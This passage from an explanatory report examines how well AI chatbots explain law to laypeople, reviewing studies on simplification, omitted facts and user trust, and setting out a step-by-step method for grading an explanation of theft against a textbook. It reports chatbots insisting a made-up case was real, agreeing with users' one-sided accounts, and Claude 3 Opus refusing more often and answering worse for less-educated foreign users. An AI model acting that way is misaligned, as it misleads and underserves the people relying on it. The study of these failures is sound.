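When readers could see the text while answering, those with the original got 44.3% of the questions right and those with the simplified version got 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points. The gain was about the same when readers could not look back at the text. Biomedical papers showed a gain of 14.6 points, but legal texts showed only 3.5.

The legal gain of 3.5 points could well be due to chance, although Guidroz and colleagues call it significant. The biomedical part had almost as many participants and the same number of questions, and its 95% confidence interval extended about six points on either side of the result. A similarly wide interval around the legal gain would include zero.

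The five legal texts were three Wikipedia passages on legal doctrines, a clause from a sample rental contract, and a California notice about home safety features. None was a statute. The questions asked readers what the passage stated, such as why window security bars might be unsafe, not to apply a rule to new facts. The 3.5-point gain therefore shows at most that readers were slightly better at finding or remembering what they had read.

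Gemini's version of the Californian notice also contains a real example of careless sentence splitting. The original warns that a garage door opener or pool barrier may not meet the standards for automatic reversing devices "or" those for pools. Gemini split this into two sentences and wrote that the opener or barrier "also" might not meet the pool standards, which changed a warning about one possible fault into a warning about two.

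This notice also has an odd question, which asks why the pool might be unsafe. The expected answer is that the barrier might close automatically. Neither version of the text supports that answer, and a gate that closes by itself is normally a safety feature. Readers could reach the answer only by ruling out the other options, such as cold water or the lack of a lifeguard.

Simplification also raised readers' confidence by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, and the increase was significant for the legal texts. This is welcome when the simplified text is accurate, but a version that changed the law's meaning would probably raise confidence too, because it would be just as easy to read.

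The participants were paid survey-takers with no personal interest in the texts. Someone facing eviction might read a simplified clause far more carefully than they did, or might read the original more carefully and so gain less from the simplification.

Two earlier experiments with GPT-4 tested other kinds of legal text. In July 2023, Ash and colleagues gave 120 people summaries of US Supreme Court decisions. Legal professionals at the website Justia wrote some of the summaries, and GPT-4 wrote the others for a seventh-grade reading level (about age 12 or 13). Readers of GPT-4's summaries correctly identified which side the court had favoured about 80% of the time, 11 percentage points more often than readers of Justia's. Guessing between the two sides would have been right half the time. GPT-4 could therefore convey the outcome of a well-known case to more people, but the experiment did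 not test whether they understood the court's reasons.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Learning Complex Legal Concepts through Storytelling*, tested whether stories help people understand legal doctrines. They gave 136 people Wikipedia's definitions of the doctrines, and about half of these people also got a GPT-4 story illustrating each one. Some questions asked readers to predict the outcome of a new situation, and others asked about limits or exceptions. These questions test understanding that is much closer to what a person needs from an explanation of a statute.

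Stories helped people who were not native English speakers. Their accuracy rose from 72% to 82% on predictions and from 69% to 85% on limits and exceptions. Native speakers showed no significant change, though their score on predictions fell from 79% to 74%. GPT-4 was given both the definition and the story when it wrote the questions, which may have favoured people who had read the story. However, two legal experts checked that the definition was enough to answer the questions.

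Plain English written without AI has also helped readers. MIT News reports that non-lawyers recalled about 38% of what they read in legal documents and 45% to 50% of what they read in plain-English versions. But people can recall a document without knowing what follows from it, and most of this research has used contracts and other documents rather than provisions of an Act.

No published experiment seems to test whether laypeople understand a model's rewrite of a statute. Le's study comes closest, but the laypeople who read its explanations of statutes only rated how easy the explanations were. A test of understanding would have to distinguish errors in the rewrite from readers' misunderstandings. For example, someone who perfectly understood the eleven-word version of theft could conclude that keeping wages paid by mistake is not theft, because nobody "took" anything. To tell whether the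 rewrite or the reader was at fault, researchers would need to ask the same question of people who had read an accurate explanation.

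## Laypeople's questions and their trust in the answers

A chatbot can explain the right provision accurately and readably and still mislead the person who asked, because its answer depends on the question. Suppose someone asks whether taking back their own car is theft. The chatbot gives a fair statement of section 1, answering that theft requires property "belonging to another", so people can't normally steal what they own.

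The chatbot then asks where the car is. It is at a garage, which has repaired the brakes and is waiting for payment, and the owner plans to drive it away at night with a spare key. This changes the answer, because under section 5(1) of the Theft Act, property belongs to anyone who has possession or control of it. The car therefore belongs to the garage too, and taking it can be theft. In *R v Turner (No 2)* (1971), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man who had done much the same thing. The chatbot would still have to ask what the owner believes, because under section 2 a person who sincerely thinks they have a legal right to take the car is not dishonest.

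The owner had no reason to mention the unpaid bill, because in everyday speech a car belongs to whoever bought it. Someone who reads "belonging" in that sense won't see why the garage's position matters. People often leave out a fact because they have misunderstood the word that makes it relevant.

### Questions built on a mistake

Other questions rest on a false assumption. For *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) collected answers from GPT-4o and UK lawyers to 18 questions modelled on real ones from an online forum. In one, a council had refused planning permission for a metal fence and told the person to put up plain timber. GPT-4o took the refusal as a sign that the fence broke the rules and advised the person to comply. The lawyer questioned whether the fence needed permission. A fence within certain height limits usually doesn't, whatever its material or colour,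 unless the property is listed or in a protected area. Someone who followed GPT-4o's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

In another question, a man had received a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". No UK Act has that name, but GPT-4o repeated it as if it were real and described an offence of obstruction under it. The lawyer said that the ticket presumably referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and that the question left some doubt about whether the man had been driving a car.

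Early chatbots handled such questions badly. For *ChatGPT, I Have a Legal Question?*, Ryan and Hardie (2024) took six problems from their university law clinic, worded them as a layperson would, and put them to ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4, Bing and Bard in May and October 2023. One parent asked whether they could go to court because an ex-partner had stopped paying child maintenance under an informal agreement. The courts can't enforce such an agreement, and the parent has to apply to the Child Maintenance Service, which works out the amount afresh. All four chatbots wrongly described some route through the courts.

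Only 13% of the 24 first answers were correct. 42% were too general to be useful, 25% misstated the law, and 21% relied on the law of another country, usually the United States. A follow-up question about English law helped, but only if the user knew to ask it. GPT-4's first answer to a woman who had lost her job because she was pregnant was based on American law. After the follow-up, its answer included the three-month limit for bringing a claim, which was missing from the other chatbots' answers. All four products have changed greatly since then, so these results are now of historical interest.

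### A program that asks the questions

One way to deal with missing facts is to have an expert decide in advance which ones matter. JusticeBot, a rule-based program for landlords and tenants in Quebec, leads users through simple questions and gives them information that experts have written. *ChatGPT as an Artificial Lawyer?* (Tan, Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023) compared it with ChatGPT on three invented disputes. JusticeBot brought out facts that users tend to overlook, such as whether a tenant had notified the landlord of a problem or how late the rent was.

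ChatGPT was better at understanding what people wrote. It handled typing errors and muddled descriptions, and recognised bed bugs as a pest infestation. But it also made up provisions and cases, and when the researchers asked whether one of these cases was real, it replied that it was.

Tan and colleagues worked at the laboratory that built JusticeBot and chose disputes within its subject, so the comparison favoured the program. Its main advantage is that it can't reach a result without asking for the facts the result depends on, which would be true whichever disputes they chose. Its drawback is that experts have to write and maintain every path. A general chatbot could in principle ask equally good questions about any area of law.

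### Whether current models notice what is missing

In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on Chinese civil cases in October 2026, first measuring how much laypeople leave out. Eight law students and eight students of other subjects read about real disputes for two minutes each, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as the claimant. The law students included 86.6% of the facts that experts considered decisive. The other students included 68.1%, in messages that were nearly as long. The sample is small, and people remember their own disputes better than a page they have just read, but someone who remembers a dispute perfectly can still fail to see which facts matter.

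Zhang and colleagues then gave three leading models accounts that lacked decisive facts. The models' answers mentioned that information was missing in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases. They predicted the court's decision outright in 34% to 41% of cases, and in another 20% to 32% they gave general advice without explaining why the missing facts mattered.

For the main test, the researchers prepared a complete and an incomplete account of each of 432 cases and told ten models to ask a question whenever they needed more facts. Claude Opus 5 was the best at distinguishing complete from incomplete accounts, with an average F1 score of 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. When the models had to ask something, Claude Opus 5 asked at least one useful question in 74% of the incomplete cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 73%, and LawLLM-7B, a small Chinese legal model, in 39%. Asking questions generally improved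 the models' predictions of the court's decisions, but they were still 24% worse on average, in relative terms, than predictions from complete accounts.

These figures don't directly measure errors in explanations, because experts had deliberately removed the decisive facts, another language model played the client, and predicting a judgment is harder than explaining a provision. A chatbot can also explain a rule properly without knowing the user's facts, as long as it makes clear which facts would change the outcome. The results suggest that models seldom do this unless told to.

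A model may also adopt the user's version of events and look for law to support it. *DLawBench* (2026), another test built on legal consultations, describes this as a hidden form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. The model may state the law correctly but apply it to unverified facts.

Georgia Appleseed's *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using* (2026) describes a mother who asked ChatGPT for help after her son's school suspended him for ten days for fighting. ChatGPT told her that the school had probably broken federal law by not testing him for a learning disability, and drafted a letter threatening legal action. But she had never asked for an evaluation, and nothing she described suggested a disability so obvious that the school should have noticed it. A lawyer would have asked about both points before writing anything. The mother called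 Georgia Appleseed, a legal charity, instead of sending the letter, and her son was back at school the following week.

The charity then gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini four detailed scenarios based on parents' real conversations. A lawyer, an advocate and an AI model scored the 12 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. At least one rater flagged each of five answers as potentially harmful, for example because a parent who followed it could miss a deadline. Three of the five came from ChatGPT. All three chatbots scored 4.42 out of 5 for plain language, so parents could not have spotted the potentially harmful answers by how clearly they were written. The chatbots handled federal education law fairly well but rarely mentioned the Georgia statutes that govern school hearings.

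Twelve answers are too few to rank the chatbots or estimate how often their answers are harmful, and one rater's concern was enough to flag an answer. Georgia Appleseed also offers parents its own AI tool. The pilot's scores are less useful than the kinds of error it found.

### Tidy facts in legal tests

Most of the tests described in earlier sections gave the models clear and complete facts. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that such tests therefore reveal little about how well AI serves people without lawyers. Before a model receives a typical test question, somebody with legal training has picked out the relevant facts, put them in order and identified the legal issue. Lou and Shin call this work lawyering, and they call the remaining task legal reasoning. Legal reasoning scores measure how well a model does under the best conditions, but people without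 lawyers supply long stories that bury or omit important facts and include popular misconceptions about the law.

They also predict that the gap could widen. Developers who compete on tidy questions will mainly improve the answers lawyers get, and nobody will notice if everyone else's answers stay the same or get worse.

There is good evidence that laypeople present facts less well than lawyers. Lou and Shin cite a survey of US federal judges and court clerks, and an experiment in which retired judges compared claims by laypeople and lawyers without knowing who had written them. The judges rated the laypeople's claims lower overall, though there were exceptions in both groups. LexPilot's findings are consistent with this.

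The evidence that models cope badly with such material is more mixed. Lou and Shin write that models silently fill in missing facts 41.1% of the time, citing a study by Yang and colleagues. But that study tested instructions with unstated requirements, and the models met those requirements 41.1% of the time, which is closer to a success than a failure. Lou and Shin also cite falls in performance of 20% to 33% from typing errors, but these figures come from a 2023 study of adversarial prompts, which researchers had altered to cause mistakes. Ordinary typing errors probably do less harm.

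Lou and Shin tested three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, on 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. They put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word, or surrounded the question with up to 60 sentences about beautiful scenery. Accuracy generally fell, but more typing errors did not always mean a lower score, and with 100 questions a fall of a few points could be chance. Few people type that badly, and Lou and Shin present the experiment only as a starting point for discussion. It also left every relevant fact in place, so it did not test the omissions and misconceptions that matter most to their argument. LexPilot, published four months later, tested omissions and found a substantial effect.

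Lou and Shin also write that every legal benchmark they know of uses facts that lawyers have prepared, but at least one earlier benchmark, *PLawBench* (January 2026), did not. In one of its tasks, the model gets a client's one-sided account and has to list at least 25 questions, including some about unfavourable facts that the client may have concealed. This is a fair test of a model working as a lawyer, though few chatbot users would answer that many questions.

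Lou and Shin base their prediction of a widening gap mainly on a finding that training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer unanswerable questions. This is a plausible concern, but nobody seems to have followed successive models on both tidy and untidy legal questions, so the prediction remains untested. Their main point does not depend on the prediction. A model that scores 95% on a lawyer's summary of the car dispute may still give the owner the wrong answer, because the owner's question won't mention the garage.

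### Answers that depend on who is asking

A model can also give two people different answers to the same question. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added short biographies of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology study appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the models it tested (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B) date from 2024 or earlier.

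Claude 3 Opus showed the clearest effect. It answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly without a user biography, 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian, and 69.3% for an Iranian with little schooling whose biography was otherwise closely matched. Part of the drop came from refusals, which were not counted as correct. Across both sets of questions, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreigners with weak English and 3.6% of questions without a biography. Some of its replies imitated broken English.

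The other models were less consistent. In the same matched comparison, GPT-4's science score fell only slightly, from 96.2% without a biography to 95.4% for the less educated Iranian. Llama 3's score fell from 88.7% to 66.0%, but it also fell to 67.4% for a highly educated American, so including any biography may have affected Llama 3 more than what the biography said.

Few of the questions were about law, and the biographies were caricatures. One imaginary user introduces himself as Alexei from a "small village in Russia" and says that book learning is not his strong point. Hardly anyone begins a legal question like that. But many chatbots now store details from earlier conversations, so a model may have similar information about a user even when the question doesn't include it.

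Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B in conditions closer to everyday use. They took 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots and added the same new question to the end of each, such as whether an employee can refuse to let an employer track their phone. Both models gave different answers to different groups. Llama 3 was more likely to tell women than men that the law favored them. Compared with White users, Qwen3 was more likely to say this to Black users and less likely to say it to users of mixed ethnicity. On government benefits, both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified, even though eligibility did not depend on gender.

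The study measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. Kearney and colleagues also chose the legal questions on which each model was least certain, which makes the differences look more common than they would be in ordinary use. The legal bias tended to run in opposite directions in the two models, so no group could expect better answers from both.

How well people write in English may also affect the answers they get. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open models on writing tasks and found that the least fluent prompts got substantially worse responses than the most fluent. Models reflected users' vocabulary and style but did not copy their spelling mistakes. If the same is true of legal questions, setting out the facts clearly will help more than correcting the spelling.

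### Answers that change from day to day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), fact checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable throughout, and the chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases. In one of these, a chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

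Full Fact also found recurring errors of the kinds that affect explanations of statutes. Chatbots presented old rules as current, and several described the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied across the whole UK. Asking again the next day may not correct such an error, because the chatbot may rely on the same outdated page.

A model can answer the same question differently because it chooses its words partly at random, because a web search finds different pages, or because the developer has updated it. A person who asks twice and gets contradictory answers knows that at least one is wrong. Two matching answers are much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model can repeat its mistakes. In the spacecraft test by Simpson and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 made each of seven mistakes ten times.

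### Whose advice people would follow

Schneiders and colleagues used the 18 questions, including those about the fence and the ticket, in three experiments with a total of 288 people in the UK. In the first two experiments, each person read nine answers by GPT-4o and nine by lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

| Experiment | People | Mean rating for GPT-4o | Mean rating for lawyers |
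|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Source hidden, repeated with new people | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People preferred GPT-4o's advice by a small but statistically significant margin when they did not know the source, but the difference was no longer significant when they did.

In the third experiment, 110 people tried to tell lawyers' answers from GPT-4o's. Given one answer of each kind, their ratings would correctly pick out the lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most readers could not reliably tell who wrote an answer from its style.

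The researchers did not check whether any of the advice was correct, so the preference for GPT-4o is not necessarily a mistake. The lawyers were also at a disadvantage, because they worked unpaid and had to fit their advice into a short summary without questioning the client. GPT-4o's answers were shorter but scored as harder to read, so simple wording does not explain the preference. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality, and note that lawyers tend to hedge while models sound confident. If confidence appeals to readers, they might trust an answer less for saying that more facts are needed, even though it would be a better answer.

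People who say they would act on advice about an invented problem might not do so if the problem were real. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153 first-hand accounts on Reddit by people who had used AI for their own legal problems between January 2023 and January 2026. Only 17.3% described checking the AI's output independently, for example against an official source, with a professional or with another model. In 19.6%, people asked other Reddit users to assess the output while they could still change course. Most accounts mentioned neither kind of check.

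Some of these people may have checked the answers without saying so, and people who post on Reddit are not typical of everyone with a legal problem. Other people are more wary. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, quotes one respondent who would never rely on AI in a legal dispute and another who would use it to look for points they had overlooked.

In 15 of the 153 accounts, people compared the answers of several models. One user made the models "argue with each other" to expose errors. Comparing answers can catch a citation that only one model has invented, but it can't supply a fact the user left out. If the car's owner asked two chatbots the same question and neither asked where the car was, both could answer that people can't steal their own property.

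## Checking an explanation against a textbook, step by step

A second chatbot can repeat the first one's mistake, so a person who wants to check an explanation needs something more dependable to compare it with, usually a textbook. But simply reading the two side by side isn't enough. It is easy to see that each sentence of an explanation resembles something in the book, and much harder to see what the explanation lacks. A more careful comparison has eight steps:

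1. Fix the jurisdiction and the date for which the explanation has to be right.
2. Choose a current textbook on that jurisdiction's law and check its account against the statute.
3. List the key points in the textbook's account and give each one a weight.
4. Split the explanation into single claims.
5. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the reference account.
6. Mark each key point as stated, distorted or missing in the explanation.
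7. Calculate precision and coverage.
8. Whatever the scores, fail the explanation if an error in it would change what a reader does in a way that could cost them money, a right or their liberty.

Most of this procedure, including the lists, the marks and the two scores, comes from published methods of grading answers. Several legal tests also have a version of the fail rule. The check of the textbook against the statute and the combination of all eight steps are new. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole, so it is better suited to finding errors and comparing explanations of the same provision than to certifying a chatbot.

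### Preparing the reference account

Before opening any book, the checker has to decide which country's law the user needed and for what date.

The statute may have changed since the textbook went to press. For UK Acts, legislation.gov.uk lists changes that its editors have not yet made to the text, though its page for *Theft Act 1968, Section 2* (1968) carries a warning that the revised version may not be fully up to date.

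Court decisions need a separate check. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 11 Interactive key cases*, which accompanies a criminal law textbook, explains that an act the owner authorised can be an appropriation if the owner was deceived. A checker can therefore reject the explanation "theft means taking without permission". But the resource says the Supreme Court "suggested" the *Ivey* test of dishonesty, so the checker has to add the 2020 decision that made the test binding in criminal cases.

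The weighted list of key points dates back to at least 2003, when the organisers of TREC, a US government programme for testing search systems, began grading answers by the facts that a good answer should contain, which they called nuggets. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes how an assessor lists the nuggets, labels each one "vital" or "okay" (useful but inessential), and then looks for each one in every answer. The assessor looks for the idea rather than the wording, so an answer can contain a nugget without sharing any words with it.

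*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) gives vital nuggets a weight of 1 and okay nuggets 0.5. The same ratio works for theft. Each of the five elements gets a weight of 2, because a court can't convict without all of them, and each of the three beliefs in section 2(1) that rule out dishonesty gets 1. The ratio is still a judgment, and an honest finder may care more about section 2 than about the definition of property. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes combining several assessors' ratings to make the choice less personal.

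Lawyers can write much more detailed lists of criteria. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), they wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each of 500 legal questions, each with a weight from −10 to 10. Each criterion tests one thing, and no two penalise the same mistake. Nearly half the questions are of the kind that non-experts ask. The best of 20 models scored only 0.50 out of 1 on the full legal set.

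Writing a separate list for each provision seems worth the effort. Nagl's research review, *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), concludes that criteria written for the particular task do more than anything else to bring a model judge's marks into line with human ones. Such criteria also help human graders agree with each other.

Nagl also describes two rules of German examination law that suit this comparison. Examiners may not mark a defensible, well-argued answer as wrong just because it departs from the model solution, and they may not penalise an error a second time when later reasoning follows from it. If a textbook reports an unresolved dispute, the key point should therefore be that the dispute exists, and an explanation should not lose marks for preferring the side the textbook's author rejects.

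### Marking the explanation

Lawyers already split answers into claims, though usually in their heads. For *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they review an answer. They typically broke it into separate assertions, checked whether each was correct and relevant, and then looked for serious omissions. The researchers, who worked for the legal AI company Robin AI and for Amazon, had a language model imitate this by tagging each assertion as correct, incorrect or irrelevant and adding the missing ones.

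A sentence is worth marking only if a reasonable layperson might act differently because of it, which is the test used in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026). This test includes "You have 30 days to appeal" but usually excludes "deadlines vary, so check the local rules." If every sentence counted, a chatbot could raise its precision by adding uninformative sentences that are unlikely to be wrong.

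A claim that the textbook does not address may still be true. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge and human evaluators agreed on 88.3% of answers to Korean legal questions. When the judge wrongly rejected an answer, it was usually because the official reference answer was short and the judge treated the extra detail in a more specific answer as an error. A human checker can avoid this mistake by checking claims missing from the textbook against other sources, starting with the rest of the statute, and reporting the results separately.

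The checker then looks for each key point from the list in the explanation. A key point is "stated" if the explanation gives it with every qualification that matters, "distorted" if the explanation gives it in a way that changes the rule, and "missing" if it is absent. The grading instructions in *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) similarly use the label "partial" for an answer that contains the core idea but "misses a critical qualifier", and they treat a contradicted point as absent.

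Partial credit is risky for statutes, where the qualifier may be what separates lawful from unlawful conduct. This procedure therefore gives a distorted key point no credit, as the strict version of the TREC score does. The two scores are:

Precision = number of supported claims ÷ number of all claims

Coverage = total weight of the key points stated ÷ total weight of all key points

The check needs to measure both precision and coverage. An explanation that said only "theft must be dishonest" would have perfect precision but almost no coverage, while a long one could state every key point and still make a dozen false claims. The nugget method measures only coverage, as Pradeep and colleagues acknowledge. Enguehard and colleagues use "precision" to mean the share of correct assertions that are relevant, so their figures are not comparable with precision figures from this check.

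### An explanation of theft, marked in full

Suppose someone in Leeds asks a chatbot in December 2026 what theft is, and gets this invented answer:

> In England and Wales, you commit theft if you dishonestly treat someone else's property as your own, without the owner's permission, and intend to deprive them of it permanently. Property includes money and goods, but you can't usually steal land. You are not dishonest if you believe you have a legal right to the property. If you find something and don't know who owns it, keeping it is not dishonest. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

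The reference account consists of sections 1 to 6 of the *Theft Act 1968* and the textbook publisher's summary of *Gomez*. The explanation makes ten claims.

| Claim | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Theft requires dishonesty | Supported | Section 1(1) |
| 2. The person must treat the property as their own | Supported | Section 3(1) |
| 3. The owner must not have given permission | Contradicted | *Gomez* |
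| 4. The property must belong to someone else | Supported | Section 1(1) |
| 5. The person must intend to deprive the owner permanently | Supported | Section 1(1) |
| 6. Property includes money and goods | Supported | Section 4(1) |
| 7. Land can't usually be stolen | Supported | Section 4(2) |
| 8. A person who believes they have a legal right to the property is not dishonest | Supported | Section 2(1)(a) |
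| 9. A finder who doesn't know the owner is not dishonest | Contradicted | Section 2(1)(c) requires a belief that reasonable steps would not reveal the owner |
| 10. The maximum sentence is seven years | Not addressed | Sections 1 to 6 do not deal with sentences |

Precision is 7 ÷ 10, or 70%. However, eight of the ten claims are true, because the claim about the maximum sentence matches section 7 of the Act.

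| Key point | Weight | Mark | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | 2 | Stated | 2 |
| Appropriation, which is possible even with the owner's consent | 2 | Distorted | 0 |
| Property | 2 | Stated | 2 |
| Belonging to another | 2 | Stated | 2 |
| Intention permanently to deprive | 2 | Stated | 2 |
| Belief in a legal right, section 2(1)(a) | 1 | Stated | 1 |
| Belief that the owner would consent, section 2(1)(b) | 1 | Missing | 0 |
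| Belief that reasonable steps would not reveal the owner, section 2(1)(c) | 1 | Distorted | 0 |
| Total | 13 | | 9 |

Coverage is 9 ÷ 13, or 69%. Giving distorted points half credit would raise coverage to 10.5 ÷ 13, or 81%, which is generous for an explanation that misstates what appropriation is.

The sentence about finders is enough on its own to make the explanation fail. Someone who finds a phone on a bus may not know whose it is but could easily find out by answering the next call. After reading this explanation, they might keep the phone and be convicted of theft. The error about permission is less likely to affect an ordinary reader, though it could reassure someone accepting large gifts from an easily influenced friend, as in *Hinks*.

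Precision and coverage measure whether an explanation agrees with the law, not whether anyone can understand it. A chatbot that copied out the definition in section 1(1) would get 100% for precision and 10 ÷ 13, or 77%, for coverage. It would beat the invented explanation on both scores, but it would be of little use to a person who doesn't know what "appropriates" means.

The scores also depend heavily on the list. The invented explanation gets full marks for dishonesty without including the *Ivey* test. If the list included that test as a ninth key point with a weight of 2, coverage would fall to 9 ÷ 15, or 60%. The list also omits the borrowed season ticket and the car at the garage, so an explanation loses no marks for leaving them out. A checker who knows what the reader plans to do should add the points relevant to that plan.

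### Errors that good scores should not offset

When an answer's score is the sum of its points, good sentences can make up for bad ones. Under Akyürek and colleagues' scheme, an answer can lose ten points for a "critically detrimental" error and regain them by meeting one criterion worth ten. *LexRubric* (2026) also uses negative criteria, including one for "clearly wrong or misleading legal information". The same problem arises wherever such penalties are simply added to the other marks.

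In other grading schemes, a single serious error can decide the result. Under the honesty criterion in *PLawBench*, an answer loses a point or two for a minor slip, but loses all the points for helping a client falsify evidence or treating speculation as fact. In *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026), a model judge identifies the claims a sound answer needs. It marks an answer "partial" if one of them is missing and "incorrect" if the answer gets a claim wrong.

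Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, apply the principle most strictly, in a test of contract clauses written by language models. Each clause gets a risk score from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (highly likely to cause litigation) on each of nine dimensions, such as legal soundness, completeness and drafting style. The final score is simply the worst of the nine:

Final risk = max(score 1, score 2, …, score 9)

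A clause with eight scores of 1 and one score of 5 therefore gets an overall score of 5. Averaging the scores would give 1.4, which would make the clause look almost ready to use.

The test covered 8,869 clauses written by four small, cheap models, and 23% of them were at level 4 or 5. GPT-5.4 Nano did best, with 13% at those levels. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote fluently and averaged only 2.6 even on its weakest dimension, but 28% of its clauses had at least one defect at level 4 or 5, so averages would have hidden much of the risk.

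Under this rule, one mistaken mark can give a sound text a bad final score. If a grader wrongly reports a serious defect 2% of the time on each of nine dimensions, and these errors are independent, about 17% of sound clauses would get a bad final score. In this study, a panel of three language models assigned the marks and people reviewed only about a tenth of the clauses, so some of the bad scores may be wrong. The fail rule for explanations has the same weakness, so a second person should confirm the error before anyone relies on a fail.

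### Whether the cited law fits the question

Many chatbots now cite sources for their claims. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that a claim has "legal warrant" only if its source exists, supports that exact claim, applies in the relevant place and type of proceeding, is current on the relevant date, and has the legal force that the answer attributes to it. A dissenting judgment, for example, can't support a statement of what the law is. Under this test, a link to a real statute on the right subject isn't enough reason for a checker to accept a claim.

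The main example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A chatbot says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule does set a 30-day limit for appeals, but the next subparagraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Checking only that the citation exists and is relevant would miss this error.

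They propose seven labels for the relation between a claim and its source:

| Label | Meaning | Example from the law of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | The source states the claim | Section 1(1), for "theft requires dishonesty" |
| Inferential support | The claim follows from the source by a legal step, such as applying a definition | Section 5(1), for "a garage's possession can make your own car belong to another" |
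| Partial support | The source supports only a narrower claim | Section 2(1)(c), for "finders who don't know the owner are not dishonest" |
| Contradiction | The source refutes the claim | *Gomez*, for "it isn't theft if the owner agreed" |
| No address | The source is on the subject but silent on the claim | Section 1, for "the maximum sentence is seven years" |
| Out of scope | The source does not apply in that place, at that date or in that proceeding | *Ghosh*, for the test of dishonesty in 2026 |
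| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none decides the point | A borderline case that no court has decided |

These seven labels are more informative than the three marks in the textbook comparison, which makes them better for a checker who wants to correct an explanation as well as score it. Using the three marks, a checker would mark the claim about finders as contradicted because it is false as a general rule. The "partial support" label shows that adding the words about reasonable steps would correct the claim.

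The evidence for the scheme is slight so far. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six questions and three answers to each, which gave them 42 pairs of claims and sources to label. They designed the answers, without using a chatbot, to show that a citation can be real and relevant while the claim fails. The pilot therefore shows that people can apply the labels, but not how often chatbots make these errors. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that their proposal would be weaker if the labels rarely changed the verdicts of existing tests.

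The grading also covers how the answer handles the question. A good answer may need to narrow a claim, ask for a missing fact, warn of a risk or correct a false assumption. In the pilot, answers that only told the user to consult a lawyer failed because useful information was available. Such an answer also does poorly in the textbook comparison because its coverage is zero, even though it makes no false claims.

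To reflect how much harm an error could do, Taranukhin and Shwartz give each claim a weight for low, medium or high risk:

Risk-weighted error = total weight of the unsupported, overbroad or out-of-scope claims ÷ total weight of all claims

They leave the weights to the people designing the test. If a low-risk claim has a weight of 1 and a high-risk claim a weight of 3, an explanation with four correct background statements and one wrong deadline has an error of 3 ÷ 7, or 43%, compared with 20% if all claims count equally. In the theft example, all ten claims have the same weight because criminal liability is high-risk, so the two false ones give an error of 20% with or without weighting. That would be misleadingly low for an explanation that could get a finder convicted. Taranukhin and Shwartz use a veto for such cases. An answer that presents an unsupported deadline or eligibility rule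 as settled law gets no credit for how it handled the question.

Marking up the answers to one question takes an estimated 10 to 20 minutes, and a difficult question takes another 20 to 40 minutes of a lawyer's time. Few people with a legal problem will do this much checking, but an advice charity could do it once for each of the provisions its clients ask about most.

### Why word-overlap scores are a poor substitute

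Researchers often avoid this work by having software count the words an answer shares with a reference text. BLEU measures how many of the answer's words and phrases appear in the reference, and ROUGE mainly measures how many of the reference's words and phrases appear in the answer.

Simply counting the words an explanation shares with the textbook can score a false explanation above a correct one. If the reference sentence is "A finder is not dishonest if they believe the owner cannot be found," deleting "not" reverses the rule but keeps 12 of the 13 words, so the false version scores 92%. "Keeping lost property is honest when you think nobody could trace whose it was" is a fair paraphrase, but it shares only the word "is" and scores 8%. This problem particularly affects plain-English explanations, because their purpose is to replace the original's words.

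Nair and Anish (2026), in *Vichara*, found such a conflict when testing their system, which predicts the outcome of appeals in Indian courts and explains each prediction. Three practising advocates rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, 25 explanations from each of four models, and software compared the models' explanations with ones written by experts. The table gives the overlap scores for the larger of the two sets of cases.

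| Model | Clarity | Link between facts and outcome | Usefulness | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
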